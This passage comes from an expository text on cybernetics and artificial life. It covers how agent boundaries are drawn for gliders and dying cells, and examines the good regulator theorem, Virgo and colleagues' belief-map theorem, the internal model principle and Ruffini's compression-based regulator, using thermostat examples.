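For the small thermostat without a dial, the search over one step would, surprisingly, choose the room as the agent. The thermostat's information, as before, has no value on their entropy measure. But scrambling spreads the room's temperature over five values instead of three and raises its entropy from 1.5 to 2.25 bits, so the room's information is worth 0.75 bits. Over two steps, the value is zero for both. Measuring success by whether the room stays in range doesn't favour the thermostat either, because scrambling treats both sides alike and the information is then worth the same whichever part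 is called the agent.

### Two hard cases

A glider eventually leaves all its original squares behind, and its survival depends on squares that are not part of it. A good set can be defined without dividing the grid into glider and environment, as all the grid states that contain a glider. Its largest regulating set then depends on every square. To identify the glider's squares at each step, an observer can use the network of processes that Beer and colleagues worked out.

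Biehl's patterns can also follow a glider in principle. A search for useful information would have to regroup the squares as the glider moved. Markov blankets are less helpful. If the starting states inside and outside the ring are unrelated, the full history of a ring two squares thick separates any patch of the grid, with or without a glider, from the rest, because no square in the ring touches both sides.

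The other hard case is McShaffrey and Beer's kind of model, in which a cell's variables disappear when it dies. McShaffrey and colleagues describe three cells with one essential variable each, so their joint states fill a three-dimensional region. When one cell dies, the other two continue in a two-dimensional region. The definition of a good regulator assumes a fixed set of agent states, so it cannot directly represent the loss of a variable. A modeller can add a "dead" state to the agent and leave it out of the good set, which is enough to tell whether the agent survives. But the modeller must also account for the remains. The molecules of a burst cell belong to the agent at one moment and to the environment at the next, and they may affect the cells still alive.

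A Markov blanket that depends on a steady state is poorly suited to marking the boundary of an agent that can die. If a cell can die and nothing replaces it, the system eventually settles into a steady state without the cell. Researchers could restrict the analysis to a period when the cell is alive and changing little, but they would need some other way to decide when that period ends. Di Paolo and colleagues object more broadly that living things keep changing which variables matter, as when an infant who crawls learns to walk. They regard this as incompatible with the free energy principle in its present form, but they don't rule out a future version that could allow for it.

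Causal borders might still work if researchers recalculated them at every step, but Juel and colleagues did not test this. Biehl's patterns can end, but the score does not show why. A self-produced boundary disappears when the processes that maintain it break down, so it accounts for both the moving glider and the dead cell. But deriving such a boundary requires a complete list of the processes involved, which no one has for a real cell.

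## Must an agent that stays viable have a model of its environment?

An on-off thermostat keeps a room within a temperature range using one switch and two switching temperatures, and nothing inside it looks like a model of the room. Yet a well-known cybernetics slogan, taken from the title of Conant and Ashby's (1970) paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, implies that the thermostat must be a model of the room. They concluded that anyone who designs a regulator has to build a model, and that a brain has to model its environment to keep its owner alive. Writers still repeat the claim. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants that regulation requires internal models and denies only that having one makes a system conscious.

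### What Conant and Ashby proved

In Conant and Ashby's proof, a system takes a random state, a regulator responds with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby first describe success as keeping the outcome within a set of good outcomes, much as a viability-based definition does. But in the proof itself, success means minimizing the entropy of the outcome.

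The main step is to show that, with such a regulator, the system's state determines the outcome. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives an example with three equally likely system states. In two of them, the regulator always produces outcome A. In the third, it chooses with equal probability between an action that produces A and one that produces a different outcome, B. A then has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the action that produces A, the entropy drops to zero. The argument works in general because shifting probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy.

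A regulator might still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome, which Conant and Ashby call unnecessary complexity. A regulator without it has exactly one action for each state of the system, so its behaviour is a function from system states to actions, and they count such a regulator as a model. They admit that other regulators can be just as successful. The theorem therefore covers only the simplest of the best regulators, although the title suggests that it covers every good one.

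This sense of "model" is also very weak, because the function may be constant. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator, and its angle is a function of the hole's location but carries no information about it. The small thermostat, by contrast, is not a model of the room in this sense, because its heater may be on or off at 21 °C, so its action is not a function of the room's temperature.

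John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that copies its input counts as a model. The proof also works for a regulator that has to infer the state from other data, but it shows only that the regulator acts as if it had inferred the state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that depend partly on chance. None of these versions makes low entropy a good test of success, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F would pass.

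Many artificial life agents do their tasks with no apparent model. The best-known examples are the vehicles that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined in the 1980s. One has two light sensors, each wired to the wheel on the opposite side. A brighter light on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns towards the light. Horibe and Suzuki attribute the vehicle's apparent goal to the observer's interpretation, since the vehicle contains no model. But its wheel speeds are a function of the light's position, which is all that Conant and Ashby's theorem requires, so the vehicle is consistent with the theorem even though it contradicts the slogan as most people understand it.

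### Beliefs as sets of possibilities

Virgo and colleagues keep the claim that the agent must have a model of its environment, but they change what "model" means. An observer interprets each state of the agent as a belief about the environment, and the agent has a model if its states change as a reasonable person's beliefs would. The beliefs are possibilistic, meaning they list what could be true without giving probabilities.

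Suppose someone in the small model room knows that the temperature is 20 or 21 °C and turns on the heater. The temperature must now be 21 or 22. If the thermometer reads 22, only 22 is left. More generally, if *B* is the set of environment states that the person considers possible, *a* is the action and *s* is the sensor value, the new belief is

update(*B*, *a*, *s*) = {*y*′ : (*y*′, *s*) = *e*(*y*, *a*) for some *y* in *B*},

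where *e* is the environment's evolution function. Virgo and colleagues also let the person forget. Someone who has just read 22 may choose to remember only that the temperature is 21 or 22. But nobody may rule out a state that the evidence leaves open.

A belief map *ψ* gives each agent state *x* a set *ψ*(*x*) of environment states. It is consistent if, for every agent state *x* and sensor value *s*,

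update(*ψ*(*x*), *r*(*x*), *s*) ⊆ *ψ*(*u*(*x*, *s*)).

The left side is what a person with the agent's belief would conclude after taking the agent's action and getting the reading *s*. The right side is the belief the observer attributes to the agent's next state. This belief may be vaguer than the person's conclusion, but not more specific. If the agent's current belief makes a reading impossible, the left side is empty and the condition holds automatically.

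Virgo and colleagues obtain the belief map from a regulating set:

*ψ*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}.

For the thermostat with a good range of 20 to 22 °C, *R* is the four-state cycle, so *ψ*(on) = {20, 21} and *ψ*(off) = {21, 22}. Each belief allows two readings, so there are four updates to check.

| Present state and belief | Reading | Updated belief | Next state and belief | Consistent? |
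|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, {20, 21} | 21 | {21} | on, {20, 21} | yes |
| on, {20, 21} | 22 | {22} | off, {21, 22} | yes |
| off, {21, 22} | 20 | {20} | on, {20, 21} | yes |
| off, {21, 22} | 21 | {21} | off, {21, 22} | yes |

The thermostat cannot retain the exact reading. Its heater can be on after a reading of either 20 or 21, so the belief for "on" has to include both temperatures, even though the latest reading shows which one is correct.

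### The 2025 theorem

The key lemma is that *R* is forward-closed exactly when *ψ* is consistent. To prove it, take any pair (*x*, *y*) in *R*, which by the definition of *ψ* means that *y* belongs to *ψ*(*x*). In one step, the environment moves to some state *y*′ and produces a reading *s*, and the agent moves to *u*(*x*, *s*). *R* is forward-closed exactly when the new pair (*u*(*x*, *s*), *y*′) always belongs to *R*, which means that *y*′ always belongs to *ψ*(*u*(*x*, *s*)). For a given *x* and *s*, the states *y*′ that can arise from states *y* in *ψ*(*x*) are the members of update(*ψ*(*x*), *r*(*x*), *s*). So *R* is forward-closed exactly when *ψ*(*u*(*x*, *s*)) always contains all of these members, which is the consistency condition.

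If the set is not forward-closed, the belief can exclude a temperature that actually occurs. In the thermostat example, if the observer used all six states of *G* instead of *R*, the belief would be {20, 21, 22} whether the heater was on or off. With the heater on, the reading could be 23, and the thermostat would then switch the heater off, but the belief for "off" excludes 23.

The observer also needs to attribute a goal. The normative map is

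*φ*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *G*},

the set of environment states in which the agent's goal is met while the agent is in state *x*. For the thermostat it is {20, 21, 22} in both states. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a subjective good regulator if *ψ* is consistent, *ψ*(*x*) lies within *φ*(*x*) for every *x*, and *ψ*(*x*) is non-empty for at least one *x*. Such an agent always "believes" that its goal is met, and its actions never lead it to expect otherwise.

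Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with good set *G* and regulating set *R*, exactly when it is a subjective good regulator with the corresponding *ψ* and *φ*. The proof matches the two definitions condition by condition.

| Condition on the regulating set | Condition on beliefs and goals |
|---|---|
| *R* is non-empty | *ψ*(*x*) is non-empty for some *x* |
| *R* is forward-closed | *ψ* is consistent |
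| *R* lies within *G* | *ψ*(*x*) lies within *φ*(*x*) for every *x* |

The thermostat passes because {20, 21} and {21, 22} both lie within {20, 21, 22}. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this theorem does not require the agent to be as simple as possible or to observe the environment's whole state.

The beliefs depend on which regulating set the observer chooses. If the good range is 19 to 23 °C, the four-state cycle still gives the beliefs above, but the largest regulating set gives {19, 20, 21, 22} for "on" and {20, 21, 22, 23} for "off". The thermostat is the same in both cases, but an observer who chooses the largest set describes it as less certain.

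Beliefs can also be false. Suppose the heater breaks while the thermostat is on and the room is at 20 °C. The room cools to 19, a reading inconsistent with the belief {20, 21} if the heater were working. The thermostat stays on, and an observer who keeps the same interpretation still attributes to it the belief that the room is at 20 or 21.

### Beliefs about food

The theorem also covers agents that regulate only themselves. Suppose an animal walks towards a plentiful food supply at an unknown distance. Each step uses one unit of fuel, and the animal dies if it runs out before reaching the food, where it refuels fully. The good set contains every joint state in which the animal is alive, so *φ* allows any distance while it lives and none once it is dead. With three units of fuel, the animal survives if the food is at most three steps away. Under the largest regulating set, the belief attributed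 to it is therefore that the food is at most three steps away. After two steps without reaching food, it has one unit left and "believes" that the food is at most one step away.

These updates are consistent, but the animal had no evidence for its initial belief, which is just the condition that must hold for it to survive. If the food is ten steps away, the animal will keep "believing" that it is about to eat until it dies. The result shows only that beliefs change consistently, whatever their source, which is much weaker than proving that animals learn about their surroundings.

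### Doorstops and detectives

Virgo and colleagues apply the theorem to a doorstop, which holds a door open by being there. The doorstop has one state, one action and one sensor value, so it has only one belief. An observer can interpret it as reasoning that the door is now in one of the states in *R*, and that any state in *R* leads to another state in *R*, so it has no need to change its mind. The belief stays the same however complicated the door's dynamics or *R* may be. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously.

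A detective is at the other extreme. Suppose there are four suspects and a witness gives one of them an alibi. The detective's state changes, and the belief that goes with the new state leaves three suspects. If the witness had cleared someone else, the detective would have entered a different state with a different belief, so the attributed model reflects what the detective has found out. Virgo and colleagues explain the difference by how closely the agent is "intertwined" with its environment, but they don't yet have a measure of this.

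Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers both doorstops and detectives by allowing some models to be trivial. One may doubt that such a broad theorem is informative, but they reply that any theorem about every good regulator has to cover both. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

This reply explains the apparent counterexamples, but it gives up most of what made the slogan interesting. *R* and *ψ* contain the same information in different forms, so anyone who knows the regulating set learns nothing new about the agent from its belief map. The map also doesn't show whether the agent uses its sensors. The sensorless timer from an earlier section has the same largest regulating set for 20 to 22 °C as the thermostat, so the two have identical beliefs. The timer doesn't need to forget, because heating turns {20, 21} into {21, 22} and cooling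 turns it back.

Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives some information now and more later, and acts only after the later information arrives. It stores as little of the earlier information as it can without making worse decisions. The later information determines which decision problem it faces, and the possible problems are so varied that any difference in the probabilities it should assign to the system's states would change the best choice in at least one of them. Wentworth proves that what the regulator stores must then be equivalent to the full set of those probabilities, given the earlier information. A weather forecaster who doesn't know which question someone will ask tomorrow is in roughly this position.

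An agent that only has to stay viable rarely needs a detailed model of its environment, because it doesn't have to make the best possible decisions and can ignore any difference that never threatens its survival. The thermostat, for example, needs to remember only one bit. Wentworth's result suggests that detailed models are more likely to be found in agents that face many different tasks and have to remember information between them.

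### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham developed a related result in control engineering, the internal model principle, for linear systems in the 1970s. It rests on much stronger assumptions. The standard example is integral action, which removes the steady-state error of a proportional controller. In the room with a setpoint of 21 °C, the accumulated term settles at 16 when it is 5 °C outside and at 11 when it is 10 °C outside. Each constant outside temperature corresponds to one value of the term, and both stay constant while the room is at 21 °C. To cancel a sinusoidal disturbance, a controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency.

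Baltieri and colleagues set out a general version with four assumptions:

1. The environment produces disturbances, and nothing affects it in return. A separate "plant", such as the room, responds to both the environment and the controller, and the controller can observe the plant's whole state.
2. From every starting state, the system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. From then on, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
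4. Each remaining state of the environment occurs with only one state of the plant and controller.

A model in this setting is a simplified copy that runs in step with the original. More exactly, it is a function *μ* from the original's states to the copy's states, with

*μ*(next state of the original) = next state of *μ*(present state of the original),

and every state of the copy has to stand for at least one state of the original. The first three assumptions imply that the controller is a model of the whole system, including itself. Adding the fourth makes it a model of the environment.

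The small thermostat doesn't qualify, because its next action depends on the reading even within its cycle. The timer ignores the room, as the principle requires, but it cannot bring the room back into range from 18 °C. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a controller that must react to noise to stay within a margin of error also violates the assumption that it can ignore the plant. That excludes most organisms, which stay within their limits by continually responding to what happens. They also find it hard to justify the assumption that each environment state occurs with only one state of everything else.

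A commenter on *The internal model principle*, an explanatory post, objects that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The post's author largely agrees, but says Wonham's point is that successful real-world controllers satisfy the assumptions.

The resulting models can still be trivial. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* gives the example of two accurate clocks in different towns. Each is a model of the other, but moving one clock's hands does not affect the other. The post takes another example from Thobani, in which high and low waves alternate every hour on a beach. If the first wave is high, it throws a radioactive rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock's radioactivity shows whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. Together with the rock's location, this determines whether the present wave is high or low, so the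 rock is a model of the waves. Thobani concludes that a real model must also make predictions about its target that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. The rock fails this test because it does nothing with its information.

Baltieri and colleagues connect the principle to beliefs by inverting *μ*, so that the belief for each controller state is the set of environment states that *μ* assigns to it. When the accumulated term is 16, for example, the belief is that it is 5 °C outside. They prove that these beliefs always update consistently, as a possibilistic version of Bayesian reasoning. But the reasoning is unusually simple, because observations never affect it. The beliefs also can't overlap, since *μ* gives each environment state only one controller state. The thermostat's beliefs {20, 21} and {21, 22} do overlap, so belief maps are the more general kind of model.

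### Regulation as compression

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, does without most of these assumptions by measuring success and models in terms of program length. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A thousand zeros have a low complexity, while a thousand coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about 1,000 bits or more. Ruffini treats the world *W* and the regulator *R* (here a program, not a regulating set) as two programs that interact for a fixed number of steps, and records the world's output *x*. The regulator is good if the output is simpler when it is on:

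Δ = *K*(output when off) − *K*(output when on) > 0.

The regulator contains a model of the world if describing the two together takes fewer bits than describing them separately. The number of bits saved is

*M* = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*).

Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more likely in advance, with each extra bit halving the probability. After someone has seen the output *x*, the probability of any pair of programs that could have produced it is then roughly 2 to the power *K*(*x*) − *K*(*W*, *R*). The world's program can print the "off" output by itself, so *K*(*W*) must be at least about as large as that output's complexity. Combining these facts gives

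probability of (*W*, *R*) given *x* ≤ *C* × 2^(*M* − Δ),

where *C* is a constant. If Δ is 20 bits and *M* is only 5, the pair's probability is at most *C*/32,768.

| Result | Main assumptions | What a model is | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model principle | success from every start; a controller that then ignores the plant | a simplified copy that runs in step | the controller copies the environment |
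| Its Bayesian reading | the same | beliefs that never overlap and ignore observations | the copy can be interpreted as reasoning |
| Virgo and colleagues | at least one regulating set | beliefs that update consistently | every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model |
| Ruffini | no randomness; shorter programs are more likely | shared information between two programs | a large Δ counts against any pair that shares little |

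Of these versions, only Ruffini's compares the outcome with the regulator to the outcome without it. An ordinary home thermostat lets the temperature swing up and down, so it lacks the internal model that exact regulation requires, but Ruffini counts it as having one because it makes the temperature more regular than the weather alone would. The small model room has no weather, so without the heater it stays at 18 °C, which is no harder to describe than the endless cycle of 20, 21, 22 and 21 that the thermostat produces. The thermostat is therefore not a good regulator in Ruffini's sense, although it keeps the room in range. Predictable outcomes score well on Ruffini's measure, as they do on Conant and Ashby's entropy, whether or not they are good.

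Ruffini draws a stronger conclusion from the bound, that a regulator with a large Δ very probably shares a lot of information with its world, but this doesn't follow because the bound applies to one pair of programs at a time. Suppose a radio plays 1,000 bits of random static unless someone holds down the mute button. Muting it makes Δ about 1,000, but "always hold down mute" is a very short program, and a regulator can't share more information than it contains. Each particular sequence of static is extremely improbable, as the bound requires, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and their combined probability makes a muted radio a likely explanation of the silence.
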